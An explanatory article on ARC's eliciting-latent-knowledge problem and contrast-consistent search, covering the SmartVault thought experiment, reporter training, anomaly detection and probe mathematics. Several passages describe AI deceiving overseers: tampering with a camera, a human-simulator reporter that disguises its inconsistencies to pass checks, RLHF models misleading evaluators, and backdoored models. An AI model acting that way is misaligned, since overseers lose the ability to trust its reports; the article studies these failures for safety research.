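# Contrast-Consistent Search and ARC's Problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge

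## How can a language model know something it does not say?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including when people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). This method searches a language model's internal state for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, without using examples that a person has marked true or false.

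Latent knowledge is information that a model uses or encodes internally but may not state in its output. Saying that a model "knows" something does not imply here that it is aware. In the weakest sense, "the model knows that a conclusion is valid" means only that something inside the model differs reliably between valid and invalid conclusions. It is harder to establish whether such a difference represents the model's own view, and much of the dispute over CCS is about this question.

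### Training and truth

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This objective does not measure whether the text is true. People write many false things, so the most likely continuation of a text may be false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, raises this as an objection to simply asking a model what it thinks.

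*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured this effect by testing GPT-3 and other models of the time on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The results show that a model can repeat more human errors as it gets better at imitating human text. The 58% figure does not measure everyday truthfulness, however, because Lin and colleagues built part of the set by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

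GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 instead of 152,643, presumably because it had not learned to multiply. The false answer about the mirror seems to have a different cause. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay, imagines a follow-up question about whether broken mirrors really bring bad luck, and guesses that the same model would call this a superstition. If so, the model had the correct information all along, and the first question did not bring it out.

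After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on human judgements. In the most popular method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. Raters can reward only what looks right to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 41.0%. The size of the effect may not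 carry over to other settings, because the evaluators had little time and the models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the same mechanism can occur whenever checking is imperfect.

Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm whatever the user believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when agreeable responses are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. That condition is plausible because *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three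 open models after every stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Models that had learned only from raw text and example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they showed after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Both results can be true because the proof is conditional. Whichever stage contributes more, training a model to imitate text or to win people's approval does not reward truth as such.

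### Activations, directions and probes

A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's output to compute a new vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Only the last layer's vector is converted directly into scores for the next token, called logits, which are then converted into probabilities. Ordinary users don't see the activations, but anyone who has the model's parameters can record them.

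Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Much research on the insides of models assumes that a feature, such as the input's sentiment or truth, corresponds to a direction in that space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

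*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence for it in one model or dataset does not necessarily apply to another. A failed search for a feature may also mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong one. Researchers who had trained a network on moves from the board game Othello tried to read from its activations whether a given piece was black or white, and were right only 62–75% of the time. When they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, their accuracy rose to 99%.

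The instrument for such a search is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can read it as a probability:

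*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that a probe for truth had the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the constant *b* = −2. A statement with the activation (3, 1) lies 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along this direction, a distance called its projection. Adding the constant gives 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, which is the probe's probability that the statement is true. A statement at (1, −0.5) has the projection 0.2 and gets a probability of about 0.14. A third, at (−1, 4), is far from the first but gets the same probability, because the two points differ only at right angles to the probe's direction, and such differences don't affect a linear probe's output. The points with a probability of exactly one half form a straight line in this example. In more dimensions they form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and *A Primer on the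 Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes linear probes as learning this kind of boundary.

A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as settled in the probing literature.

### Methods and measures

A researcher can find *w* and *b* by supervised learning, which uses examples labeled with the correct answers, or by unsupervised learning, which uses examples without labels. Logistic regression is the standard supervised way to fit a linear probe. It picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the given labels most probable.

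Principal component analysis (PCA) and *k*-means clustering are both unsupervised, meaning they need no labels. PCA finds the direction along which the points in a dataset are most spread out, then the next most spread-out direction at right angles to that one, and so on. K-means sorts points into *k* groups by assigning each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating until the groups settle. Neither method uses information about which statements are true. If the statements in a dataset differ more in tone than in accuracy, PCA will tend to recover tone. Even when it does recover truth, somebody still has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

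Probes are usually compared with zero-shot answering, in which the researcher asks the model the question without giving it worked examples from the task or extra training on it. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where one sets the cut-off between yes and no, so the two measures can differ dramatically.

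### How large is the gap?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained a single edit that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A logistic-regression probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

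Villuri and colleagues then found that the model's logit for YES always exceeded its logit for NO, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. This margin alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. Shifting the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81% without using the activations. In a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. Most of the information that seemed hidden was present in the logits but lost when they were reduced to a yes-or-no answer. Not all of the probe's signal came from logic, since the probe still scored 0.82 with the premises removed, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded odd by themselves.

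*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a less disappointing result for factual recall. The researchers collected up to 1,000 different answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A logistic-regression probe beat the best score they could derive from the models' output probabilities by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the designation B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When asked to judge each candidate answer, it scored "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though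 the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

A badly chosen threshold cannot explain that gap, because Gekhman and colleagues measured only how the answers were ranked. The two studies used different tasks and models, and the safest reading is that the amount of knowledge a model does not express varies widely and that output probabilities are the first place to look for it.

### Why human labels run out

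Both of those probes learned from labels. People can write labels for facts such as who makes a bus, but not for information that only the model has. Christiano and colleagues built their problem around this situation, where humans are unsure what is going on and so their answers are not reliable training data.

Besides adding noise, wrong labels favour the rule "say what the labeller believes" over the rule "say what is true". If a labeller makes one mistake in a thousand statements, the first rule fits all 1,000 labels and the second fits 999. With no mistakes, the two rules fit equally well, and the labels give no reason to prefer either.

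*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) measures the shortfall on a task in which a model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick out the man's. Five human annotators got about 60% right. A language model reached 80% with the bloggers' own statements of their gender as labels, and also with a method that used no labels. With the annotators' guesses as labels, it scored well below 80%. The researchers could score the model because the bloggers had stated their gender. If nobody can answer a question, there is no direct way to score the model on it.

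One response is to train on questions easy enough for people to label and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls this easy-to-hard generalization. CCS takes the other approach, unsupervised elicitation, which uses no correct labels for the task.

### Timeline

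- **December 2021:** ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge.
- **December 2022:** Burns and colleagues publish CCS, with tests on six models and ten datasets.
- **2023:** The main critiques appear. Among them, as Canavan and colleagues recount, Farquhar and colleagues show that CCS can sort statements by some other prominent property, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with them.
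- **June 2025:** Wen and colleagues apply label-free training to a large commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet.
- **February 2026:** Canavan and colleagues stress-test unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on deliberately awkward datasets, and find none that is reliable.

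## What did ARC ask for, and why did it find simple answers wanting?

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues used an imaginary security system to explain ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They considered nine strategies for training an honest model and found a way each could fail, although they thought some of the failures were far from certain.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many mechanical devices. The owner doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the second model rates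 highest.

One sequence of actions might lock the robber out, while another might let the robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so the search would not favor the first. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than a powerful AI finds ways around them.

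A predictor that correctly predicts the video in the tampering case presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the tampering explains the video. That representation is its latent knowledge. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on it, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand the trick.

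The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it only on situations that people fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy, and rely on it to generalize from these easy cases to sophisticated plans. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible, since the predictor has already computed what is happening and the reporter only has to translate. But they objected that a different reporter would do just as well in training.

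### Two reporters with the same loss

To make the objection precise, they imagined a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Inference in such a network means calculating the probabilities of some nodes from the values of the rest. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, infers the others, and reads off the second part of the video. The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different nodes. A person might have one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space.

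ARC wanted the reporter to be a direct translator. In this example, a direct translator would search the points in space, find the diamond, and give the human category that covers its position. ARC wanted to avoid a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that prediction as its answer.

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, the average penalty for answers that differ from the labels. Write *h*(*x*) for the human label in situation *x*, *t*(*x*) for the direct translator's answer, and ℓ for the penalty, which is zero when the answer matches the label:

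loss of the direct translator = average of ℓ(*t*(*x*), *h*(*x*))

loss of the human simulator = average of ℓ(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x*)) = 0

With flawless labels, *t*(*x*) equals *h*(*x*) throughout and the two losses tie at zero. Each mistaken label adds to the direct translator's loss alone.

Christiano and colleagues thought labelling mistakes were more manageable than the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Developers could penalise an answer only when some alternative is clearly better, train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and recheck the few examples that most strongly push training towards the human simulator. They thought realistic care might bring the error rate down to about one in a billion, which is what labelling a billion examples without an error would require. But even flawless labels would leave the two tied. Training that favoured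 the direct translator on perfect data could also tolerate a few errors, so they concentrated on finding a way to create that preference.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method is a game with two roles, a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible predictor for which the strategy might fail, and the builder explains which reporter should emerge in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can argue that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. Otherwise, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

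The breaker's counterexample does not have to be likely. Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argued that some parts of some models might work roughly like them, and that a method for messy models should not fail on a tidy one. The counterexample must, however, be a case where the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. They had no formal definition of knowledge and relied on human judgement, arguing that the failures they had found so far were clear-cut. For example, if a predictor gets the video right because it has worked out that a fake will replace the diamond, it is hard to deny that the predictor knows the diamond is gone.

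ARC asked for a worst-case solution, one that works however training happens to shape the model, mainly because it feared a sudden breakdown. A method that depends on people being able to follow what an AI is doing may work until AI systems surpass them, then fail with little time left to find another. The worst-case standard also speeds up research, since researchers can reject a strategy on paper in less time than it takes to run an experiment. The drawback is that it can rule out methods that would work on every model anyone actually builds, which an average-case standard would keep.

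A solution also had to be competitive, meaning it should need only slightly more computation than training the same model without requiring honesty. Several of the counterexamples depend on this condition.

### Better training data

One way to break the tie is to find training examples where the truth and the ordinary human answer differ. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the video, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a better observer, one who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it still fails if the AI exploits a property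 of transistors that nobody understands.

AI assistants might close that gap by teaching people more of what the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest and effective, but objected that this approach could take too much compute. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, whereas people learn by forming and testing ideas they can understand. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why each protein folds that way. Within a competitive compute budget, people may therefore be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows, and the reporter can still imitate the best-informed human that the budget allows.

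A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, avoids this drawback by searching directly for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions. But the best net may no longer contain familiar nodes such as "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict videos without knowing how to answer a question about the diamond.

That mismatch led ARC to what it called ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts in a model's picture of the world with human ones. *ARC's first technical report* (2021), which announced the work, presents this matching as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how much of the remaining problem it covers, and said it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Much of the rest might lie in models that learn or search for plans while they run.

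### Penalties on the reporter

If the data cannot separate the two reporters, training might favour one for its internal structure. In machine learning this is called regularization. Developers add a second term to the loss,

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, the one with the lower penalty wins.

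Penalising complexity may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator only needs to store how each human concept appears in the predictor, but that can take more space as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People in such a world might see only the total number of live cells in each large block and recognise a few kinds of object from how those totals change. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern for every object, so it grows in proportion to the patterns, while the rules people use to reason about the objects grow more slowly. With large enough patterns, the human simulator is simpler.

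Speed could separate the two reporters instead. The human simulator has to infer every answer, while the direct translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. But even lookup may be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, and the human inference needed for the training questions may be easy. Harder questions could be added, such as ones that depend on an encrypted message, but both reporters might fail to answer them. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever dataset might still give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage, and considered this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones.

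A related penalty applies to reporters that use the later stages of the predictor's computation. If a robber steals the diamond and the fake screen over the camera tears an hour later, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the tear, because a person would notice nothing until then. But the penalty can fail if a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. In that case, what people will believe is settled before the theft is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer sooner than the direct translator, but it will wrongly say that the diamond is safe.

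The last of these structural penalties relies on a translator working with only one predictor. It might check whether the diamond is present by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, a rule that would produce gibberish in any other network. The human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with many predictors, and one could penalise it for that. But a bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor, outputting nonsense when paired with any other, and otherwise answering as a human would. The description takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws would be.

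### How a bad reporter can look consistent

All of these penalties apply to one situation at a time. A human simulator gives the most convincing answer for each video, so its answers to different videos might be inconsistent. It might report tampering in one scene and deny it in a nearly identical one because the evidence is visible in only one of them.

Christiano and colleagues considered a subtler case. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Across a range of possible action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some sequences share a property X that looks innocent, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, but helps corrupt the camera's data. The predictor therefore assigns a 49% chance to tampering when X is present. People can see X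 but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%.

With X present, the diamond appears safe in about 50% of the predicted videos. A human simulator treats successful defence and tampering as equally good explanations, so it gives each about 25%. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06). The simulator gives only 0.5% for both, because a person who has found one explanation for the video no longer needs the other. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for successful defence and 0.5% for both, which is consistent with independence. The negative correlation in the simulator's answers comes from human inference, and training could penalise it.

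A bad reporter can learn to hide this. It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for combinations of properties where human inference would create a suspicious correlation, and shifts its answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the video. To choose the direction, it must determine whether people expect the diamond to appear safe too often or too rarely when X is present. If this required running the whole predictor many times, honest translation might take less computation. But a model only slightly better than the human one could reveal many of the same errors. If the human Bayes net has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* would take almost no computation by comparison.

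They also had a more general reason to expect that some way of cheating always exists. If none did, consistency alone would be enough to identify the truth, but people often face several consistent stories and choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. The same concern applies to CCS, which uses a much simpler consistency requirement. But Christiano and colleagues called their own argument far from watertight, and thought that some consistency check might yet make honesty the easiest strategy.

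ARC was more optimistic about combining methods in practice. If ARC suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe, it would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering, so one honest reporter would be enough to block a plan that involved tampering.

### The prize

Christiano and colleagues wrote in the report that they hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

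ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed strategy. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) records 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round, with $70,000 going to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It did not adopt any of the proposals as a solution, and by the end of the year it was pursuing an approach already sketched in its own report.

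### From answers to reasons

Of the approaches in the report's appendices, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas the human simulator searches for a consistent story. In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* developed this idea into a plan that doesn't use a reporter.

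The approach starts with a set of videos in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. Researchers find an explanation, called π, of how the predictor's internal workings produce that appearance. For example, the cameras might pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. For a new plan, researchers check whether π still explains the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but the atoms have not stayed in place, so π no longer applies. This check, called mechanistic anomaly detection, does not require anyone to know how the tampering was done.

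Let *f*(*x*) measure some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be the average on the trusted data. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that produce the variation on the trusted data, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but here whether an input is anomalous depends only on whether the model handles it in a new way.

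ARC suggested testing the idea on small problems with known answers. One uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors. In every training example, a single glider (a small moving pattern) travels from the first sensor to the second, so the second detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first. The detector then has to recognise cases where two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart. Another test uses backdoors, where someone has trained a model to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger. A detector should distinguish these inputs from clean ones because a different mechanism produces the output.

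The weak point was the word "explanation". It is infeasible to prove mathematically that a large network's parameters make diamonds stay put, so ARC looked for a looser standard, which it calls a heuristic argument. Such an argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent until someone points out a connection. For example, a number near *n* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *n*. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *n*)². These probabilities sum to infinity over all *n*, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. The same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes *n* and *n* + 1, which is false, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Unlike a correct proof, which never needs revising, the estimate has to change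 when someone points this out.

Nobody had a general set of rules for heuristic arguments. In an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope that formal rules would let researchers define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically. In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center devoted about a third of its research to formalising heuristic arguments and another third to using them to detect anomalies. Finding explanations for a large network was another problem, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that it would prove impossible.

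### The programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Any amount of testing before then could miss the problem, but an analysis of the model's internals might reveal it.

This kind of estimation now dominates ARC's work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which one ARC researcher writes for himself and not the whole organisation, presents the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that for any network design, some mechanistic method of estimation does at least as well as sampling (running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results), on average over random networks of that design. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition yet, but the guiding rule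 is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

The same researcher illustrates the rule with whole numbers below 2³⁰, each of which scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, a surplus of 40. If they estimate the average by sampling, they assume the unchecked numbers are similar and get 40/1,000, or 0.04. If they estimate it mechanistically, they presume the unchecked scores cancel out and get 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero. If the unchecked scores don't cancel out, there should be a reason, and someone who finds it can correct the mechanistic estimate.

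ARC has a method of this kind that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, when their parameters are random. It works by tracking statistical summaries of the activations from layer to layer. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms, and one of its researchers described the progress in 2025 as the fastest since 2022. These results are still some distance from the SmartVault, because random networks have learned nothing and so have no latent knowledge to elicit. For trained networks, the *Mike's-Eye View* post says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning learned structure into a better estimate.

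Work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center post, nobody has turned the idea of a good result "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The post's author cannot say how the method would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center also drew attention to a sequence of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, on the obstacles to its plans. One obstacle is that novelty doesn't always mean tampering. If a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots and the vault defeats them with its own swarm, the diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data. A strict detector would raise a false alarm here, but loosening it might make it miss real tampering. Another obstacle is that some of a model's behaviour has no deeper explanation inside the model. For example,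 a model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did. If researchers accept such facts without a deeper explanation, they need a principled reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way.

ARC currently responds to the problem of brute facts by separating the data from the model. Researchers may learn about the outside world from samples, because the world has not been shaped to fool them, but they must explain mechanistically everything the model does with its inputs. This makes the task clearer but much larger. Cryptography poses another problem, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters could be scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to follow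 the structure as it forms during training.

Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so gradient descent could find both. He gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

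## How does contrast-consistent search work, and what did its authors measure?

Contrast-consistent search trains a linear probe so that the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1. It requires access to a language model's activations and a set of questions with two mutually exclusive answers, but it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The questions can be about facts ("Are cats mammals?") or procedures ("Is 22+59=237?"). Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model's representation of truth has to give a statement and its negation opposite values, and that few other features in the model would do so.

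### From a question to two probabilities

The method starts by turning each question into a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question with a different answer attached to each. For the question "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?", one copy ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". The researcher runs the model on both copies and records the activation of the last token, usually in the last layer. These two activations are called *h*⁺ and *h*⁻.

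Within every pair, these activations differ because one version is true and the other false, but also because the versions end in different words. A probe that only detected the word "positive" could give every "positive" version a probability of 1 and every "negative" version a probability of 0. The probabilities in each pair would add up to 1 but contain no information about the reviews.

To remove this shortcut, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "positive" versions, do the same for the "negative" versions, and subtract each average from its own half of the data:

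*g*⁺ = *h*⁺ − *m*⁺ and *g*⁻ = *h*⁻ − *m*⁻

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "positive" and −5 if it ends in "negative", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If half the reviews are positive, the average is (5, 0) for texts ending in "positive" and (−5, 0) for texts ending in "negative". Subtracting each group's average makes the first number zero and leaves the second unchanged. But if all the reviews were positive, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would make both numbers zero, removing the difference between true and false statements. Burns and colleagues used datasets in which each answer was correct equally often. In a real network, the ending may also affect some activations more than others, and subtracting an average cannot remove that variation.

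A linear probe then turns the centred activations into probabilities, using the same weights *w* and constant *b* for both:

*p*⁺ = σ(*w* · *g*⁺ + *b*) and *p*⁻ = σ(*w* · *g*⁻ + *b*)

### The two losses

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all the contrast pairs.

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when the probe assigns a probability of 0 to at least one of the answers.

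Suppose the probe gives the "positive" version a probability of 0.9 and the "negative" version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Training pushes both probabilities down slightly because they add up to more than 1, but it mainly lowers the 0.2, because the loss is three times as sensitive to it as to the 0.9.

Neither loss is enough by itself. A probe can reduce the consistency loss to zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. It can reduce the confidence loss almost to zero by making *b* so negative that every statement gets a probability close to 0. The table compares these degenerate solutions with other pairs of probabilities.

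| *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The confidence loss does more than rule out the answer 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with each loss alone on five datasets, using the activations of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. With only the confidence loss, it was between 81% and 100%, not far below the full method's 87% to 100%. Their probes had no constant *b*, so the probes could not give every statement a probability near 0. Schouten and Bloem then blocked the routes to the 0.5 solution in other ways, but probes trained for consistency alone still did poorly.

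They explain that if the activations hardly vary along some direction, a probe using that direction gives everything a probability near 0.5, which makes it trivially consistent. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In datasets of contrast pairs, truth is often one of these directions, though it need not be.

### From probabilities to an answer

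Both *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ estimate the probability that "positive" is the right answer. They may disagree slightly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

prediction = ½ [*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)]

In the example, this is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. If we already know that high values mean "true", the method answers "positive" when the result is above 0.5.

The prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p*⁺ is greater than *p*⁻. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the answer therefore depends only on the sign of *w* · (*g*⁺ − *g*⁻), and the constant *b* does not affect it. The step from the false version of a statement to the true one must generally go the same way along *w*, but true and false statements do not have to lie on opposite sides of a boundary. For example, a probe can give both versions a probability of 0.9 or more and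 still answer correctly.

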